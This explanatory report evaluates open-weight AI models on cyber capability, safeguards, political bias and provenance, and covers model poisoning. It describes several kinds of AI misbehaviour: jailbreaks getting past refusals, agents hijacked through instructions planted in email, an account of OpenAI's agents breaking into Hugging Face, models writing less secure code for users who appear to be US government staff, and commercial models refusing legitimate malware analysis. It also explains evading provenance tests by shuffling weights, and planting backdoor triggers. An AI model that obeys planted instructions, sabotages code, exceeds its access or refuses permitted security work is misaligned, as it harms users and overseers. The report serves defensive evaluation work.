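| Tester | Open-weight model | Skills measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
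| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The first GLM-5.3 figure comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The second comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, which used an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. The two figures differ by two or three months for the same model, so small changes in the lag from one report to the next probably mean little.

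UK AISI thinks the gap has narrowed, because it had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It adds that its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The institute is interested in the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes available without safeguards. Even when the lag is short, models can differ greatly in present ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared only two months before GLM-5.2 but scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI warns that it cannot use its estimate to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

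The first big open-weight release after that estimate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes tested it together within a week of its launch on 16 July, before Moonshot's promised deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and its most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

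Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable proprietary models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They stress that the range has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited them to a few tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

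GLM-5.3 seems to have narrowed the gap further. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers ran ExploitBench on it, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. These percentages are not comparable with CAISI's, which measure the share of milestones reached, a less strict standard. The security firm Irregular found a wider gap on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate test that was not identical. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in the firm's scenario suite.

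Open-weight models did best in one recent test. The Israeli company A Security had seven models search purpose-built web applications for planted flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is one flaw per application. The proprietary models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. The test is decent evidence that open-weight models are competitive at finding flaws in web applications, but weak evidence about long attacks or browser exploits.

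### Will the model help an attacker?

Refusals can make a capability test impossible to complete. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the same offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The missing score shows only that Claude's safeguards stopped the testers' requests.

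CAISI can avoid this problem by testing in two configurations. For its capability tests, the American developers turned off the filters around Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though the models themselves were still trained to refuse. For its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American products as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in both sets of tests, as it would for someone who had downloaded it.

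In 2025, CAISI tested models' safeguards with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

GLM-5.2's record is more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack step by step with no stated criminal purpose. It refused none of them, over as many as 300 turns.

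GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on a request's wording than on what the work could be used for, so an attacker can get help by leaving out the malicious purpose. This sensitivity to wording explains how SaferAI could report no refusals while CAISI reported many.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in the joint test either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test. The same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, so someone else needs to repeat this result, though it fits what the institutes found in the two earlier models.

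CAISI treats its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. Its tests used only prompts, but anyone who hosts the weights can also modify the model to remove its refusals. A good score therefore applies only to the unmodified model.

Refusing less isn't always worse, because defenders also need to study attacks. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A test that counts only harmful requests would give a perfect score to the models that refused this work. A fairer test would also include legitimate security work and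 report how much of it each model declined.

### Can an outsider hijack it?

An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf with tools such as email or a web browser. Someone can hijack it by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the user's passwords. The user is the victim of this attack, so training a model to refuse bad requests from its user doesn't protect against it.

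In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulation. In one of the underlying results, reported by TechRepublic, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The ratio of 12 is so high partly because the American rate is low, but a 37% chance of leaking login codes would be unacceptable in any product.

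GLM-5.2 did far better. CAISI tried to make it carry out four malicious tasks through emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination, CAISI used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on a separate set of examples. None of the attacks succeeded. A developer could have trained its model to ignore these published attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps inventing new ones for the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models and fewer than the proprietary American ones. This second test covered only one task and one route of attack, with five runs per model, and CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

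The result is still useful to anyone choosing a model for an agent. GLM-5.2 had no extra filters in this test, while the American models ran with theirs. GLM-5.2's resistance must have come from the model itself, so anyone who downloads the unaltered weights gets it too.

### Does a developer's origin show?

CAISI has also tested whether Chinese models repeat their government's positions. It asks questions about Chinese history and politics (190 in the 2025 report, according to iHLS, a technology news site) and counts how often the answers agree with inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Still, V3.1 agreed in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

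Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 report because it had changed and expanded the set of questions.

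Some of this bias could arise unintentionally. A model trained on Chinese websites learns from text that censors have already filtered, and the American models also scored above zero. But Chinese law requires models, their outputs and their training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values", so developers also have reason to train for the bias deliberately. The scores can't distinguish these causes. Because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, they do show that the bias is in the model and not only in a filter on the company's website. CAISI looked only for Chinese narratives, so its results don't show whether American models favour their own government's positions.

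Politics might also affect work unrelated to political opinions. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes a test that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran in May 2026. Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, using both cloud APIs and local copies. The prompts asked for similar coding work but described the user differently, for instance as a developer at an American defence contractor, a Chinese organisation or a Russian defence contractor. The published results cover only English prompts.

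Three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed the most. Its code for a US government agency had about 130% more flaws than its code for a generic user, or roughly seven for every three. The increases for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the government.

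Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the exception, with the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, lower than the American model's. A buyer who rejected it for being Chinese would have passed over the best performer on this measure.

Booz Allen also counted refusals on coding tasks that touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence:

| Model | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% |
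| Qwen3-Coder | 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% |

These refusals are an inconvenience, but the user can see them and choose another model. Insecure code is more worrying because it usually looks fine. A model that refuses more tasks doesn't necessarily write less secure code. DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely refused but wrote worse code for the government, while Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the sensitive tasks and wrote the most secure code.

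Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. It calls the results a snapshot from one experiment. It attributes the behaviour to how developers built the models, including the use of censored training data and the methods used to steer responses.

The result may also have more ordinary explanations. A model may write a longer program for a government agency, with more user roles and record-keeping. Longer programs tend to contain more flaws, so comparing flaws per line of code would help to check this. Any large institution might have the same effect as the American government, which a tester could check by adding a French ministry and an American bank. The result could also be due to chance. If Booz Allen divided its trials evenly, each model had about 560, spread over several personas and kinds of task, so a single comparison may rest on fairly few runs.

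I find none of these explanations fully satisfying for Qwen3-Coder, because Claude became more careful under the same description. The effect is large enough that someone else should repeat the experiment. Until then, a government agency has good reason to check code from these models closely, but only weak grounds for accusing anyone of sabotage.

### Objections to the tests

Critics object first to the choice of comparison models, which can determine whether a model looks cheap or expensive. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, because GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35% less. The next year it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, though never by more than 53%. UK AISI compared the same DeepSeek model with Opus 4.5, its closest match on cyber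 tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost about 45 times as much per task ($12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek).

CAISI did explain how it chose its 2026 comparator. It ruled out American models that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is reasonable for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, but it excludes in advance the expensive models next to which DeepSeek would look cheapest.

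A second objection is that CAISI tests local copies of Chinese models against hosted American products. Z.AI can add filters to its own hosted service, which CAISI never tested. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developer's API might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. But many people run these models without such filters, and CAISI says it chose its configuration to match that use. The comparison therefore fairly describes the safeguards a downloader gets, but it is not a fair way to judge Z.AI's hosted service.

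The testers also have a national interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement of the 2025 report to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that treats the findings as confirming old warnings about Chinese models. When CAISI later described a widening gap between the two countries, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda and noted that Artificial Analysis' index shows a roughly constant gap. Booz Allen, whose researchers recommend that the government block Chinese models by default, also has a commercial interest because it sells AI evaluation and government technology services.

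These interests are good reasons to look for independent confirmation, and some exists for cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI both rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, and Irregular placed it in a similar range. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's lower costs in 2026 and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The trend over time is less certain. CAISI's index gives equal weight to five domains and includes private tests, so it can differ from an index built another way even if both testers are honest. The findings on political narratives and government personas have had the least outside checking.

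The effects of country and openness are also hard to separate. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the proprietary models they are compared with are mostly American, so a difference between the two groups could come from either factor, or from the habits of individual companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss helps a little because it is both American and open-weight. In the scores that CAISI published alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench to DeepSeek V3.1's 40%, and 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified to DeepSeek's 54.8%. Both fell well short of GPT-5 on each test, so DeepSeek's country of origin cannot fully explain why it trailed GPT-5. Booz Allen's trials had no American open-weight model as a control. Adding gpt-oss would show whether such a model also writes worse code for some customers than for others.

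## How can a tester establish where a model came from?

A test result applies to one set of weights, so anyone relying on it needs to know they have the same weights the tester had. The model's history matters too, because a model built on another inherits much of its behaviour, including any faults. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a fault. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

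Asking where a model came from can mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Question | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | A hash that matches the publisher's | It recognises only exact copies |
| Who published it? | A digital signature | The signer may not have made the model |
| From which base model did the developer make it? | A lineage test on weights, outputs or traces of training order | The tester needs a candidate base to compare |
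| On what did the developer train it? | Training records | Outsiders usually have only the developer's word |

### Hashes and signatures

A publisher can display each file's hash next to the download so that the downloader can hash the received file and check that the two hashes match. The usual hash function is SHA-256, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. However, an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the displayed hash.

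A digital signature protects against this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a tool called OpenSSF Model Signing that signs all of a model's files together:

1. The publisher hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has, and distributes the signature with the model.
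3. The downloader hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest, which exposes any altered or missing file.
4. The downloader checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which anyone may have. Only the holder of the private key could have made a signature that passes.

The downloader still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. One solution is Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login, such as a company email account, and records it in a public log.

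A valid signature isn't evidence of how a model was trained. If a start-up downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it for a week and signs the result as its own work, the signature will pass every check, because the start-up did release those files. It would also pass if the start-up had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. A failed hash check doesn't show that two models are unrelated, either, because quantisation changes the hash completely but leaves a very similar model.

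### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a component with a known flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models, so a supplier can list the base model, training datasets, software libraries and licences.

The recipient can check some of these entries, such as the hashes of the files and the versions of any libraries that come with them. The base model and the datasets are harder to check. A supplier can hide a base model by leaving it out, and an honest supplier may not know what data went into a base model that someone else trained. If the supplier signs the bill, the recipient at least knows who made the claims and can hold the supplier to them.

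### Rakuten AI 3.0

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Developers often build on existing models. The same article reports that another Geniac-funded model, from the Japanese lab Abeja, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, were built on Alibaba's Qwen.

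Hashes and signatures would not have revealed the connection between Rakuten's model and DeepSeek's, because any further training would have changed the hashes and a signature would only have confirmed that Rakuten released the weights. A configuration file is more useful because it specifies how the network is assembled, including the name of the architecture and the number and sizes of its layers. Developers who fine-tune a model usually keep this file because the software needs it to load the weights.

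But a matching configuration is only a strong clue. DeepSeek published the design of V3, so another company could copy it and train its own weights from scratch. This has happened often with Meta's Llama. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 21 public models with the Llama architecture and found that they descended from six separately trained base models. A tester who relied on configuration files would have put all 21 in one family. A developer can also edit the file to remove a telling name. Comparing Rakuten's weights with DeepSeek's would give much stronger evidence, and anyone with enough storage can do this because both sets are public.

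### Comparing weights

Zhu and colleagues' method tests the null hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights. A null hypothesis is the assumption a tester tries to disprove. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that assumption is true.

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands, each with its own row of weights. Their order doesn't affect the output, so similar units in two separately trained models would share a position only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but not their order, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of its base.

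For each layer, the tester pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. The tester then checks whether the pairs are in the same order. If unit *i* pairs with unit π(*i*) and the layer has *h* units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units. If they pair off in order, *r* = 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and *r* = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, which could easily arise by chance. In a real layer with thousands of units, even a fairly small positive *r* is very unlikely to arise by chance. The tester converts each layer's *r* to a p-value and combines the p-values.

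The 21 Llama models form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for a computer to represent in the usual format. It also controls the false-alarm rate exactly, so a tester who requires a p-value below 0.001 will wrongly link about one in a thousand independent pairs, even if both models learned from the same data. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models on one dataset from different random starts, and the test found no link.

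Further training barely weakens the test. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, over a third of Llama 2's original training. But someone who copies a model can easily defeat the test by shuffling the model's hidden units and adjusting the connecting weights to match. The model will give exactly the same answers, but the pairs will no longer be in order.

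Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test. In many models, each layer has two sets of weights, called gate and up-projection, and a copier who shuffles one must shuffle the other in the same way to keep the output unchanged. The tester pairs the two models' units once by their gate activations and once by their up-projection activations, then checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling doesn't affect the result, because it changes both pairings in the same way. Zhu and colleagues also retrained one layer from scratch, repeating this for each of the 32 layers, and the test still caught the copies. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

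This second test also works when the two models differ in size. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Neither test shows which model came from the other, and a positive result could also mean that both came from a third.

Later work mostly tries to make a model's origin harder to disguise. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score that shuffling leaves unchanged by design, so the tester doesn't have to search for matching units. On fine-tuned models from four families, shuffling removed about 95% of the signal from a plain comparison of weights but had no measurable effect on this score. *FNF* (2026) deals with "weight repackaging", in which a developer adds or widens layers in a copied model and then trains it further. Its method compares patterns of internal activity instead of weights. *Who Built This Model?*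 (2026) combines several geometric properties of the weights into one fingerprint to reconstruct models' family trees.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the internal activity associated with refusing a request as the fingerprint. The fingerprint survives compression, fine-tuning and merging with other models, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. This is a serious drawback for safety testing because removing refusals is one of the changes testers most want to trace.

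### Comparing outputs

When a suspect model's weights are private, a tester can compare its answers with those of a possible base. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to do this. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to both models and counts how often their answers start with the same token. The tester also compares the suspect with several control models known to be unrelated to it. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the base no more often than with that control. The tester declares a link only if the results reject every null hypothesis after a correction for multiple comparisons.

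Suppose a suspect gives the same first token as the base on 70% of 1,000 prompts, and the same as the closest control on 55%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,000) ≈ 0.021

so the gap of 0.15 is about 7 standard errors. If the suspect really agreed with both equally often, a gap this large would arise about once in a trillion tests. But the calculation shows only that the suspect resembles the base more than it resembles *these controls*. The reason could be that it came from the base, or that both models learned from similar text and no control did.

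This can happen in practice. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two Pythia models that their developer had trained separately on almost the same data.

| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned version | Derived from it | 82% |
| Pythia 1.4B Deduped | Trained separately on nearly the same data | 80% |
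| Second fine-tuned version | Derived from it | 77% |
| Closest of ten unrelated controls | Trained separately on other data | 65% |

The separately trained model agreed with Pythia 1.4B more often than one of its real descendants did. With those ten controls, a tester would have concluded that the two models were related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pythia models' training data, which may have raised the agreement. But more prompts would not fix the error, because the models really are similar. In the invented example, a tester could add a control trained on much the same data as the base. If the suspect agreed with that control 69% of the time, the gap would shrink to half a standard error, too small to be evidence of descent.

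Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links it declared were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real links (its recall). Adding prompts improved recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up smaller similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more, and precision fell below 10% with only four controls chosen at random from a varied collection of models. The method is also less likely to detect a link when a developer has fine-tuned a model heavily, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try to defend it against someone who alters the outputs to avoid detection.

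Two later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) chooses its prompts more carefully, using multiple-choice questions that the base model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which other models rarely make the same mistake. A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying looks for shared wrong answers in much the same way. In one demonstration, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the base model's answer to 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model gave it to 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

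Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated pairs. That false-match rate is good when the tester already suspects one base model, but a tester who tried 1,000 unrelated bases could expect about ten false matches. The method also assumes that the suspect model's developer has not altered the model's answers to the test questions.

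*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a list of likely ancestors instead of a single verdict. The method starts with a pool of candidates and tests the null hypothesis that all are equally distant from the suspect model. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the method moves the closest candidate to the list and repeats the test on the rest. With enough prompts, and under the method's statistical assumptions, the list should contain every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In trials with 50 candidates and two true ancestors, the list contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so an unrelated model trained on similar text could still get onto the list.

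### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a test that needs no controls. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model memorizes examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model is also better at predicting the examples that came late in the base model's training, it probably derives from the base model. Even a model trained separately on the same data should not show this pattern, because the base model's training order was random.

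The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the base model's training run. For each training example, the tester finds the probability that the suspect assigns to the text and when the base saw it during training. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the two. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester can reduce noise by subtracting the score that a separate reference model gives each text.

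The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. With *n* examples, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 1/√*n*. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples, but ten with a million.

The test gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published their training data. Three of the Pythia models had p-values above 10⁻⁵, and all three had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Heavy fine-tuning can therefore hide a model's origin, but in these cases it also damaged the model.

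The same test can reveal errors in a model's documentation. According to its documentation, Pythia 2.8B Deduped was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that its developer had used the version with duplicates. A bill of materials based on the documentation would have repeated the error.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the base model's training data in order, which few developers of open-weight models publish. DeepSeek could run this test on Rakuten AI 3.0 if it kept its records, but outsiders could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would then have to trust that order, because a dishonest developer could sort the articles by how well the suspect model predicts them and present the result as the training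 order. Publishing a hash of the true order before the suspect model existed would prevent this.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Many companies use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models. The student can have a different architecture from the teacher, and its developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

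Distillation makes it harder to decide what counts as descent. A student that starts from its own random weights is independent of its teacher under Zhu and colleagues' definition, so comparing weights would correctly show no link. Its answers may still resemble the teacher's. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, report that even distilled models keep recognisable fingerprints in their text. But a model can also pick up another's style from chatbot answers posted online, so a tester who finds unrelated weights and similar answers can't easily tell whether the developer distilled the other model on purpose.

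In September 2026, the joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* made the US government's most detailed accusation of this kind. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also link specific products to teacher models, such as Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 to GPT-4o.

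Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and none of those three American models appeared before August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the campaign must have lasted longer than they say. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also include one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. These problems are a good reason to ask for the underlying evidence, though they don't show that the wider accusation is false.

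Much of that evidence is probably in the American companies' own account records. These can show that someone bought a suspicious number of answers, but not what the buyer did with them. The House Homeland Security Committee's report makes the same accusation, but it drew on the advisory, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, which could interfere with testing. A tester who opens a new account and sends thousands of questions could easily look like a distiller. The developer might then deliberately send worse answers, making the model's score too low.

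### Checking a proprietary model's origin

People who use a model through an API have no weights to hash or compare and no configuration file to read. Their encrypted connection confirms that they have reached the company's server, but not which model is running there. They can still compare outputs, and they could run the training-order test if the developer of the suspected base model supplied the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that this test would have cost about $180 on one commercial API in May 2025.

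Resellers make even the comparison of outputs less reliable. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied services that begin a conversation with the model the customer paid for and then switch to a cheaper one, which imitates the style of the earlier replies. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection rate for the substitute fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Long conversations can also make an honest service fail a test. A standard equality test of the kind Gao and colleagues used on hosting companies wrongly rejected all nine models Tian tried, because it compared replies from the middle of a conversation with reference answers from fresh ones. Tian's solution is to give the genuine model the same conversation history before comparing.

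Outsiders can establish a model's origin much more clearly when they can get its weights. Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, and confirmed that it derived from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. Outsiders could make this comparison only because Miqu-70B had leaked.

A proprietary developer could allow the same check without publishing its weights. An auditor with white-box access could compare the developer's weights with those of every widely used base model and publish only the p-values. The auditor would also have to confirm that the developer serves the same weights to its customers, who cannot check this through the API.

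## Can testing find a poisoned model?

A model with a genuine signature and a clear family tree can still be poisoned. Poisoning means planting material in a model's training data, or altering the model itself, so that it behaves as the attacker wishes. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers who have the weights can find many simple backdoors, even when they don't know the trigger. They cannot show that a model has no backdoor, and an attacker who knows which scanner they use may be able to defeat it.

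### Where an attacker can get in

| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Which models it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Publishes pages that a developer later collects for training | Both kinds |
| Fine-tuning data | Slips bad examples into the smaller datasets that finish a model, for instance while working for a contractor | Both kinds |
| An insider | Misuses access to the data, the training code or the weights | Both kinds |
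| A look-alike copy | Alters a downloaded model and uploads it under a name that people trust | Open-weight models |
| Files packaged with the weights | Adds malicious code to the download, or changes its chat template | Mainly open-weight models |

Open distribution adds the risk of downloading a look-alike copy and most of the risk from packaged files, because the person who downloads a model has to choose the right copy and load it. An API customer does neither, but a proprietary developer that builds on somebody else's download takes on the same risks. Long supply chains increase the risk because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone in the chain can introduce a backdoor.

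Malicious code and poisoned weights need different checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware in a model's files or metadata so that loading the model runs it. This is conventional malware, so ordinary scanners are the first defence. File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove most of this danger. Poisoned weights contain no malicious code, so a malware scanner won't detect them. The chat template is also separate from the weights, but it shapes every prompt the model receives. It is short enough for a tester to read and compare with the original publisher's version.

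### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

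The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training text, at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, though some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

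The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how improbable the text was, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

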